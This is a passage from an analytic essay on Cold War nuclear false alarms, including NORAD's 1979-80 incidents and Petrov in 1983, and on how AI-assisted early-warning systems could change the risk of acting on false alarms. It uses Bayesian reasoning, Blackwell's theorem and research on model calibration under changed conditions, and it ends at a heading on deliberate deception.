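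The equipment was very new, and six months later DDR&E (1961), the Pentagon's research directorate, still called the radar network only "partially operational". NORAD officers therefore had good reason to distrust it, but accounts of the alarm give other reasons for their disbelief. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling and not a strong source, NORAD's deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, called off the alert because he reasoned that the Soviet Union would not launch a massive strike on its own leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was visiting New York. The radar had also predicted no impact points for its supposed missiles. Both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.

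An officer who trusted the radar completely could have raised both objections. *Time* wrote that the radars had worked "too well", since they met every specification and detected a real object. The officers had no other kind of sensor to consult, because the first American warning satellites were still about a decade away. If Khrushchev had been in Moscow that day, they would have had much less reason to doubt the alarm.

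### October 1979: a radar the officers trusted

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre added William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to a conference call. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski the same day that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

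Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have brought Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, into the call. He considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

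Of all the Cold War alarms, this one comes closest to what critics of trusted systems fear. The equipment falsely indicated a missile, and NORAD vouched for the equipment. The alarm still did not reach the top of the chain of command.

American procedure may have helped officers doubt their alarms, because it separates trust in the equipment from belief in an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a memorandum on two later incidents, records that NORAD passed on a "system confidence" as well as its assessment. A crew can therefore report that a sensor is working properly and still doubt that it has detected an attack.

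The case has limits as evidence. A single missile heading for the open sea gives an officer little reason to hurry. A report of hundreds heading for American cities would have made waiting much harder. Odom also mentioned that a few weeks earlier another radar had reported a "high confidence" track that turned out to be a decaying space object. If the duty officer remembered it, he had a recent reason to be careful, although Odom did not say it influenced him.

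### November 1979: test data on live screens

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile raid. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its main computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data "inexplicably" reached the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual story, that a technician loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be replicated.

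If American officers doubted their alarms because they distrusted the computers, that distrust should be easy to find in 1979. NORAD's 427M system had come on line only that year, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress, says it did not become officially operational until November 1981, five years behind schedule. GAO had been warning since 1978 that NORAD's computers were inadequate. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had told NORAD to use standard military machines, which had so little capacity that NORAD had to postpone 49 of its requirements for missile warning. NORAD had also recognised the danger of testing on the live system and had recommended a separate computer for tests, but it did not get the money.

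Brown's report to Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), describes officers who took the display seriously until the sensors contradicted it. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began alerting other commands. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies because they received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computer. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines, although the display depicted more than 200. Officers on the conference call judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the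 president on board.

Brown was defending his department, and other accounts suggest the alarm was taken either less or more seriously than he said. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. Defense officials told the press that the alert was "taken skeptically", according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). But according to the headline of another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

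These accounts conflict, so it is uncertain how long the staff believed the display. The evidence that ended the alarm is better established, since the Union of Concerned Scientists also reports that the radar sites detected no attack. The Union attributes the early scepticism to low tension between the superpowers rather than to the computers' poor reputation. Some of the staff may well have had that reputation in mind, but Brown did not mention it.

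### June 1980: the same error twice

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles. Some time later, a display at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines.

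The fault was in a 46-cent chip in a device that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of what it was sending.

Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the missiles on the displays did not follow any logical pattern that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were receiving significantly different numbers. The differing numbers were evidence of a malfunction, but the officers found that evidence during the alarm itself. None of them said they had rejected the warning because 427M was a poor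 system, although it had put a false attack on their screens once before.

Their doubts came too late to stop the first precautions. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of a missile attack, and crews started their engines soon after the first display. Brown told Carter that this was unavoidable with bombers on the ground, because their alert status had to rise on any warning, even one that later proved unlikely. SAC then changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors.

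On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault behind the 3 June false alarm, and the fault recurred. The false data were almost identical, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), but the alarm did not go as far. On 3 June the Pentagon had convened a threat assessment conference, the president's command aircraft had taxied into position and a similar aircraft in the Pacific had taken off. On 6 June the Pentagon convened no such conference and the president's aircraft did not move, though some SAC crews again started their engines.

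The two June alarms are the closest thing in the American record to a controlled comparison. Almost the same false message arrived twice, and officers who had seen the fault before escalated less the second time. This mildly supports the claim that familiar faults make officers doubt an alarm. But other changes could also explain the weaker response, because by the second alarm the command posts had set up a continuous telephone conference and NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the error.

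Officers also reject an alarm quickly when they expect one. During a test on 6 March 1980, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent test data to the command posts as real. NORAD had told every user about the test 72 hours in advance, and the Joint Chiefs reported that everyone concerned recognised the problem immediately.

Doubt also had drawbacks. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed the false data.

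### A warning that nearly reached the president

The officers' doubts may not have reached everyone who heard the warning. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, recounted in his memoirs a story he had heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was sure that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) adds that Brzezinski intended to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation. Odom called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, and said that other warning systems were reporting no launches.

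The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely. According to the press report, the November alarm was in the morning. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m. and lasted about seventeen minutes, so "three in the morning" would be only slightly off. The number 2,200 is also the kind the faulty chip produced, though 250 is not.

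If the June date is right, Brzezinski nearly accepted the alarm when the command posts had already begun to doubt it or had dismissed it. The story is a second-hand memory and may have become more dramatic with retelling. But it suggests that a crew's doubts do not keep a leader from believing a false alarm if he hears the number of missiles first.

### Petrov's reasons, September 1983

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the warning centre near Moscow, when a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a red screen. UPI (2019) identifies the missiles in the alarm as Minutemen, which the United States kept in silos. Petrov later gave several reasons for calling it a false alarm, but some of them would no longer apply if the satellites improved.

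Stanislav Petrov thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reasoning would also have held with a more reliable system, but it depended on the false alarm showing so few missiles. If it had shown a thousand, as the NORAD test data did in 1979, the attack would have seemed more plausible.

Petrov knew the new system's faults and so distrusted it, as the historical claim requires. The evidence for this distrust is better in his case than in any of the American ones.

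The lack of radar confirmation is harder to assess. A ground radar cannot see a missile until it has risen above the horizon. Soviet radars would presumably have faced about the same delay as the American ones on Blair's timeline, ten minutes or more, so in the first few minutes they would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. The lack of confirmation became strong evidence only if Petrov waited, and something else had to persuade him to wait. The small number of missiles and his distrust of the system were therefore more important than a simple list of his reasons would suggest.

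Finally, Petrov credited his own training. He later said that other officers on his shift might have reported an attack, which supports Kania's view that known faults do not guarantee doubt. But nobody can test this guess, and Petrov may have known more about the faults than his colleagues because he had worked on the computer. If so, his remark would fit the idea that doubt came from knowing about the faults.

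He later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, so he might have decided differently if any one of these reasons had been missing. The historical record is therefore not enough to show that distrust was the decisive one.

War would not necessarily have followed if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. If the Soviet system already sent satellite warnings to the leadership automatically, as the Russian one does, his report would have strengthened the alarm, but senior officers would still have had to assess it, with radar evidence due within minutes. Too little is known about Soviet procedure to say what they would have decided.

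### Counting the causes

The table classifies the evidence for each alarm. It treats the two alarms of June 1980 as one case because the same chip caused both.

| Alarm | Prior distrust of the machine | Missing confirmation | Implausible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Possible, as the radar was new, but no one cited it | No other type of sensor to consult | Yes: Khrushchev was in New York, and there were no impact points |
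| Oregon coast, October 1979 | No: NORAD expressed high confidence in the system | Yes: no second radar track and no impact | Not cited |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | Possible, as NORAD knew the risks of live testing | Yes: satellites and radars showed nothing | Partly: tension was low |
| Failed chip, June 1980 | Not cited on 3 June, likely on 6 June | Yes: sensors showed nothing | Yes: the numbers followed no logical pattern |
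| Petrov, September 1983 | Yes | Yes, but weak in the first minutes | Yes: only five missiles |

In four of the five cases, officers doubted the alarm partly because they had no confirmation of an attack. In three cases, or four if the low tension in November 1979 counts, they doubted it partly because an attack seemed implausible. Prior distrust of the warning system is well documented only for Petrov, though it was likely a factor in the second June alarm.

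The historical claim is therefore true of one famous case and mostly unproven for the others. American officers worked with computers that government auditors had publicly criticised, but they attributed their doubts to sensors that detected nothing and displays that made no sense. They would have had the same reasons for doubt if the computers had been more reliable.

Known faults may have made officers quicker to look for evidence against an alarm, even if that evidence was what persuaded them it was false. Looking took little effort in the American command posts, because satellite data and data from one of the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles went directly to all four main posts. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, and officers elsewhere had to rely on its analysis or telephone and ask. An officer who saw no reason to telephone would have had less evidence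 that the display was wrong.

### Alarms missing from the record

The historical record contains only alarms that did not lead to war. If an officer had accepted a false alarm and his leaders had launched on it, there might be nobody left to study the case. The rejected alarms are therefore weak evidence of how likely people were to accept one. The small number of cases adds to the uncertainty. If each of the five alarms had had a 40 per cent chance of ending in a launch, all five would still have ended harmlessly about 8 per cent of the time.

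Another gap in the records may hide evidence for the historical claim. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, points out that the errors did not lead to even the lowest level of conference. Crews may have dismissed them because they were used to the equipment misbehaving. If so, the cases where distrust worked best went unrecorded. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and he was disturbed by officials' "complacency" in handling them.

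The people who described the surviving cases also had reasons to emphasise sound procedure. Brzezinski told Carter, in a summary of Brown's report on the 1979 alarm, that the system had been vindicated. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". An officer who had rejected a warning on a hunch that a computer was faulty might well have preferred to tell investigators about the satellites and radars instead.

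The favourable circumstances may not recur either. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, one or more Soviet submarines launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one missile appeared to threaten the United States. If the exercise had taken place in the early hours of 3 June, the satellites would have detected real launches while the displays were showing false ones, and the officers would have lost their best reason for doubt.

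## Fewer alarms against greater trust: the arithmetic

The Cold War record is too thin to show how readily officers would accept a false alarm from a system they trusted. The multiplication behind the smoke-detector example can at least show how readily they would have to accept one before a better system became more dangerous than the one it replaced:

*wrong acceptances a year = false alarms a year × chance that people accept each one*

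If engineers make false alarms *k* times rarer, people will accept more false alarms only if they become more than *k* times as likely to accept each one. This break-even condition is a demanding test for critics of trusted systems.

As with the smoke detectors, the result depends on how sceptical people were to begin with. The numbers in this example are invented. An old system gives ten false alarms a year, and officers accept one in 10,000, so they wrongly accept an alarm about once in 1,000 years. A new system gives one false alarm every ten years, so wrong acceptances would be just as frequent if officers accepted one in 100. If they trust the new system ten times as much and accept one in 1,000, wrong acceptances fall to one in 10,000 years. If they accept one in 20, wrong acceptances rise to one in 200 years, five times as often as under the old system. Officers who rejected 19 false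 alarms out of 20 would still look sceptical to an inspector, and at one alarm a decade it would take generations to measure their acceptance rate.

Acceptance cannot rise above 100 per cent, so a large enough cut in false alarms reduces the danger however much trust grows. In the example, a system that gave false alarms less than once in 1,000 years would reduce the danger even if everyone believed every alarm. Engineers would have to make false alarms 10,000 times rarer to reach that point.

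The acceptance rate can also rise without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose that nearly all of the old system's ten false alarms a year were so obviously false that no officer believed them, but that one alarm a decade was convincing and had a one in 100 chance of acceptance. The average for all alarms is still one in 10,000. If new software removes the obviously false alarms and leaves the convincing ones, the number of false alarms falls by a factor of 100 and average acceptance rises by a factor of 100, exactly to break-even, so the danger is the same. Anyone judging whether such software has helped therefore has to count the convincing alarms separately.

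### Figures from the American record

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used the same multiplication to model accidental war between the United States and Russia. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm would pass each stage on its way to the president. Their American figures cover 1977 to 1983, when officers held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, 999 in total, and six threat assessment conferences in total. Marsh (1985), in *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, one of their sources, counts six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980, probably the events behind those six threat assessment conferences. None led to a missile attack conference.

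About one display conference in 170 went on to the next stage, and none of those six went any further, though six cases are too few to prove much.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, apparently counting display conferences, while Brzezinski told President Carter in 1978 that there had been seven since 1960. The formula works with either count, as long as the chance of acceptance is for the same kind of alarm.

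There is almost no evidence for the last step, from the president's briefing to a launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching at once, in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a possible American submarine missile. They knew of no such case during a crisis between the United States and Russia, so they treated every chance of a launch from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of war by mistake is 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent.

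When the analysts reduced the number of false alarms in the model, the risk fell less than proportionally. This resembles the effect that critics of trusted systems predict, but it happens because the analysts have fewer examples of officers stopping an alarm, not because officers in the model have become more trusting. The model uses the number of threat assessment conferences that ended without escalation to estimate the chance that officers will escalate one. After *n* such conferences, the average estimate is 1 in (*n* + 2), which is 1 in 32 after 30 conferences and 1 in 17 after 15. Halving the number from 30 to 15 nearly doubles the estimated chance for each conference, so this part of the risk falls by only about 6 per cent.

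Otherwise the model assumes that acceptance does not depend on how reliable the system has been, which is the point in dispute. Its alarm rates are also more than 40 years old, because NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s.

Researchers have modelled the link for other kinds of warning. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté‐Cornell (1986) made people's response to an alert depend on their memory of how good earlier alerts had been. Roulston and Smith (2004) did something similar for weather forecasts in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. In their simplest version, forecasters issue a warning whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds a threshold, and the share of people who comply equals that threshold. Raising the threshold from 10 to 90 per cent therefore raises compliance from a tenth of people to nine-tenths.

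The number of needless responses is this compliance rate multiplied by the number of false alarms, and it rises and then falls as the warning threshold increases. For 100 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the average person responds needlessly about four times if the threshold is 10 per cent, seven times if it is 33 per cent, five times if it is 60 per cent and less than once if it is 90 per cent. A modest reduction in false alarms can therefore increase needless responses, even though a large one reduces them. Unlike installing a better sensor, raising the threshold also suppresses true warnings. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is "poorly understood".

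According to *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tornadoes kill more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raises expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. This is some evidence that people respond more readily when false alarms are rarer. It is weak evidence of how a general would respond, because a family that shelters needlessly loses only a little time, while a general who acts on a false alarm could do far more harm.

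### What a rational officer should conclude from an alarm

So far the chance of acceptance has been a number chosen for the example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what it should be for an officer who reasons perfectly:

*chance that the attack is real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + false-alarm rate)*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, that the system detects 95 per cent of real attacks, and that the officer acts if he judges an attack more likely than not. Over ten million days, or about 27,000 years, one would expect ten attacks, and the system would report 9.5 of them on average.

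If the system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, the officer and his successors will see about 10,000 false alarms and 9.5 true ones. Only about 0.1 per cent of alarms are real, so he never acts. If it gives a false alarm on one day in ten million, they will see one false alarm and 9.5 true ones. An alarm is then about 90 per cent likely to be real, so he always acts.

The better system has raised the officer's wrong acceptances from none to one in about 27,000 years. He weighs the evidence correctly each time, so the critics are right that a more reliable system can lead to more wrong acceptances even without complacency or automation bias. But with the old system all ten real attacks would have gone unanswered, nine or ten of them because the officer disregarded a true alarm. With the new one, only the 5 per cent of attacks that the system misses go unanswered.

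His wrong acceptances stay at zero until false alarms become rarer than true ones, which in this example happens when there is less than one false alarm in about 2,900 years. He then starts to believe every alarm, and wrong acceptances jump to nearly one in 2,900 years. Further improvement reduces them, so they are highest when the system is only just reliable enough for him to believe.

### Blackwell's theorem

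In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that explains why the new system leaves the officer better off by his own standards. Under the theorem's exact definition, one source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which adding noise to a signal makes it less informative.

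An engineer could turn the officer's new system into his old one by making it sound at random on one quiet day in 1,000 and very occasionally suppressing a true alarm to keep its detection rate at 95 per cent. Nobody could turn the old system into the new one without knowing which of the old alarms were false.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule will do at least as well, on average, with the more informative source, whatever base rate they start from and however they weigh the different errors. An officer with the new system could always add the old system's noise to its signals and decide as he used to, so he would do something else only if he expected it to turn out better.

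This general result strongly supports optimists about AI in early warning, but it has conditions. The officer has to know the error rates, reason correctly from them, and be free to choose the best action for each level of belief. The theorem also takes the chance of an attack as given, while a real opponent may behave differently once it knows how good the warning system is. And it concerns only losses as the officer counts them. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) concludes that someone whom better information leaves worse off cannot be using Bayes' rule to get the best expected result. A critic who accepts that a new system is more informative therefore has to argue that one of these conditions fails.

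The theorem also does not cover some improvements. Suppose new software cut false alarms to one day in ten million but detected only 90 per cent of attacks. Adding noise to its output could not restore the old system's 95 per cent detection without giving the officer a great many false alarms, so neither system is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense. A government that greatly feared a missed attack might reasonably keep the old one.

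### What is a response to a real attack worth?

An officer who acts whenever an attack is more likely than not treats a needless launch and an unanswered attack as equally bad. Many people would consider the needless launch much worse, since it would start a nuclear war. Whether the more reliable warning system is an improvement depends on how much worse the needless launch is.

Suppose acting means launching. Over 27,000 years, the old system led to ten unanswered attacks and no needless launch. The new one led to one needless launch and, on average, half an unanswered attack. If a needless launch is 9.5 times as bad as an unanswered attack, the two systems are equally bad. Anyone who thinks a needless launch is worse than that should prefer the old system, as long as this officer makes the decision.

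If the officer thought so too, he would demand more certainty. Someone who regards a needless launch as *R* times as bad as an unanswered attack should act only if the chance of a real attack is above *R* ÷ (*R* + 1). For *R* = 99 that is 99 per cent, so the officer would ignore alarms from the new system unless false alarms became rarer than one in about 285,000 years. Roulston and Smith apply similar reasoning to the boy who cried wolf. They put the cost to the villagers of running to help at $60 and the value of three sheep at $600, so the villagers should come if there is even a 10 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers can accept many false alarms because running to help costs them little, whereas a nuclear launch does great harm.

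The value of responding promptly also depends on what a country would lose by waiting, which is less if its submarines can retaliate later. A leader who saw no advantage in launching on warning would never do so, however reliable the system. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies a warning model to Pearl Harbor, likewise argues that judging a warning requires considering the consequences of true, false and missed alerts as well as probability.

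Those costs are hard to estimate. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes that states weigh action against inaction using a formula derived from Bayes' rule, but notes that they first need a usable probability for the severity of a war. It rejects the power-law curve because it gives no finite average severity.

Officers, generals, presidents and the public may disagree on the weights. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove that when one party gathers information and another acts on it by a fixed rule, more informative data can harm the first party. Their examples include clinical trials but not missile warning, but the same reasoning applies to citizens who pay for a warning system and leave the decision to others.

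Suppose an officer launches only when he puts the chance of an attack above 50 per cent, which means he considers a needless launch and an unanswered attack equally bad. A citizen thinks a needless launch is 20 times as bad. If an unanswered attack counts as a loss of 1 and the evidence is at exactly 50 per cent, the officer does nothing, and both expect a loss of 0.5. Now suppose a better sensor moves his estimate to either 40 or 60 per cent, with equal chances. At 40 per cent he still does nothing, and both expect a loss of 0.4. At 60 per cent he launches, with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so he expects a loss of 0.4 and the citizen expects a loss of 8. On average, the better sensor reduces the officer's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the citizen's from 0.5 to 4.2.

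Iqbal and Rainforth show that more information never hurts on average exactly when the expected loss under the rule, plotted against the strength of belief, is a concave curve, meaning one that never lies below a straight line joining two of its points. The citizen's curve is not concave because it jumps upwards at 50 per cent, where the officer begins to launch.

### When the system is worse than the officer believes

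Blackwell's theorem applies only if the officer knows the error rates. Suppose the true rate of false alarms is one day in 100,000, but everyone believes it is one in ten million. When an alarm sounds, the officer thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be real, but the true chance is about 9 per cent. He therefore acts on a false alarm about once in 274 years, whereas he would never have acted if he had known the true rate.

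| True false-alarm rate | Rate the officer believes | True chance that an alarm is real | Does he act? | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | The same | 0.1 per cent | Never | None |
| 1 day in 100,000 | The same | 9 per cent | Never | None |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 1 day in 10 million | 9 per cent | Always | One in 274 years |
| 1 day in 10 million | The same | 90 per cent | Always | One in 27,000 years |

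The system in the third row is a hundred times more reliable than the one in the first, yet it leads to far more wrong acceptances. This is the critics' argument in numbers, and it depends on overtrust. The officer's decision remains right by his own standards as long as the true rate is less than 9.5 times what he believes it to be, but in the table it is a hundred times what he believes.

An officer who admitted that he might be wrong about the false-alarm rate would behave differently. Suppose he thinks it 90 per cent likely that the system gives a false alarm on one day in ten million and 10 per cent likely that the true figure is one in 100,000. The worse rate dominates his average estimate because it is a hundred times higher. Bayes' rule then gives him a 47 per cent chance that an alarm is real, and he does not act. He would hold back even if he gave the worse rate only about a 9 per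 cent chance.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this as a central problem for nuclear warning. There is little evidence for estimating the probabilities, so they are "fuzzy", and a prudent decision has to account for both the probabilities and their fuzziness. An officer would find this hard to do if his manual or screen gave him a single reliability figure.

### Why nobody can check such a low rate

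A system's record gives an officer only a loose upper limit on its true rate of false alarms. If it has given no false alarm in *n* years, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n* a year. This is because, at a rate of *r* false alarms a year, the chance of having none in *n* years is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. Twenty years without a false alarm therefore rule out only rates above about one every seven years. Barrett and colleagues used this kind of bound to check their own model. After 37 years without a war by mistake, the record was still consistent with an annual risk of 8 per cent.

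The officer could act on an alarm if false alarms came less than once in 2,900 years, but he would need about 8,600 years without one to be confident of that. To confirm the rate he believes, one in 27,000 years, he would need about 82,000. Counting events instead of years does not help. American crews assess roughly 78,000 potential missile events a year, so a year without a false report of attack puts the upper bound at one false report per 26,000 events, which still allows three a year.

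Ten years without a false alarm would be very unlikely if the system gave one on one day in 1,000, so an officer with that record can rule out that rate. But such a record is almost equally likely whether the true rate is one false alarm in 274 years or one in 27,000, and it should increase the odds in favour of the better figure by less than 4 per cent. A quiet career therefore doesn't justify moving from "better than the old system" to "practically never wrong".

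If false alarms occur once in 274 years, an officer who serves for five years has less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. The psychologist Wickens makes the same point about automation in general in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, noting that the typical user never experiences a failure that affects 0.1 per cent of users. Whether people check less after a long run without failures has to be tested by experiment.

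Engineers can also test many years of operation in a short time by running a system on recorded or simulated data, but only under conditions they have thought to include. Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that STRATCOM's methods for estimating the reliability of its weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence.

### No real attacks to learn from

Crews can measure how often the satellites detect test launches, but not how often they would detect a large nuclear strike. No enemy has ever launched one, and it might follow attempts to blind the sensors. The detection rate in a real attack could be much lower than the 95 per cent in the example.

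The base rate is equally uncertain. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works on defence, notes that judgements of the risk of nuclear war usually rest on intuition. In the officer's calculation, an error in the base rate matters as much as an error in the false-alarm rate. If the true chance of an attack were one in ten million a day rather than one in a million, an alarm from his best system would be 49 per cent likely to be real, not 90 per cent, and he should not act. A better warning system might cause such a drop in the chance of attack if it deterred attacks, as its supporters hope.

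The base rate also changes. RAND, an American research organisation, reports a general assumption that the risk of nuclear use is higher during a conventional conflict. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack rises to one in 10,000 a day. An alarm from the system that gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000 is then 90 per cent likely to be real, so a rational officer who would have ignored it a month earlier acts on it. False alarms may be no more frequent during the crisis, but he will be ready to act on any that occur. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, crises occupy less than 1 per cent of the time but contribute about half of the risk.

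Official procedure may have had a similar effect during the Cold War. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence report. If intelligence already suggested that an attack was likely, a false alarm from one sensor could have been enough to produce such a report. Blair also wrote that in a crisis NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

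### Sensors that fail together

Independent confirmation can lower the false-alarm rate below what any single sensor could reach. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day once in a million days, or about 2,700 years.

This multiplication works only if the errors are unrelated. If just 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms came from a cause that affected both, both would give false alarms on the same day about once in 90,000 days, or once in 250 years. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, addressed this in work published in 1987. According to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing.

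Software can be such a shared cause, as it was when a false attack appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979. An AI that combined satellite and radar data could also be wrong about both at once. Its false-alarm rate would then depend mainly on its own errors, and engineers who multiplied the sensors' separate false-alarm rates would greatly underestimate it.

### AI confidence under changed conditions

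Many AI programs attach a confidence score to each answer, and Military Times reported that the Pentagon has asked companies for "confidence-scored alerts". A well-calibrated score would give an officer what he needs, the probability that a particular alarm is real, but its accuracy depends on the base rate built into it. Suppose engineers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. A score of 90 per cent then means that the evidence is nine times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event. If the real base rate is one in a million, the same evidence makes the probability of a real attack only about nine in a million.

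Changed conditions can also upset a program's calibration. Researchers study this by training a program on one set of data, testing it on another, and measuring the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 image-recognition models for eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different population of patients. Starting from a foundation model, a large model already trained on a very broad range of data, improved calibration under these changes, as did combining the answers of several models. But better calibration under changed conditions often came with worse calibration under normal ones.

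*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer and three older families of image-recognition models on a standard set of photographs and 97 altered versions of it, most of them deliberately corrupted. The older models were overconfident, and became more so as the images got worse. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary images. Altered images raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models, which partly offset the newer models' underconfidence and often improved their calibration.

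Their most worrying result for missile warning concerns recalibration, in which engineers adjust a finished model's confidence to match its record on ordinary data. On ordinary images, this reduced one model's average error in confidence from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6. But under the most severe corruption, recalibrated models from one of the newer families had an average error 3.4 points larger than without the adjustment. Tuning a warning system on everyday launches would be this kind of adjustment, and a nuclear attack would be about as far from everyday conditions as possible.

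*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method with smaller calibration errors than most of its rivals on images at every level of corruption. It also tests the method on a language model trained on easy science questions and then given other sets of questions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) notes that most earlier studies changed the appearance of the data but left enough information to find the answer. Its own tests remove some of that information. Warning sensors face both problems, because a new type of missile changes the signal and cloud hides part of it.

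These studies could measure calibration only because they all had many test cases with known answers. None comes close to the precision the officer's decision requires. The difference between a false alarm on one day in 100,000 and on one day in ten million is about a thousandth of a percentage point, far too small to show up in an average error of one or two points.

### Deliberate deception

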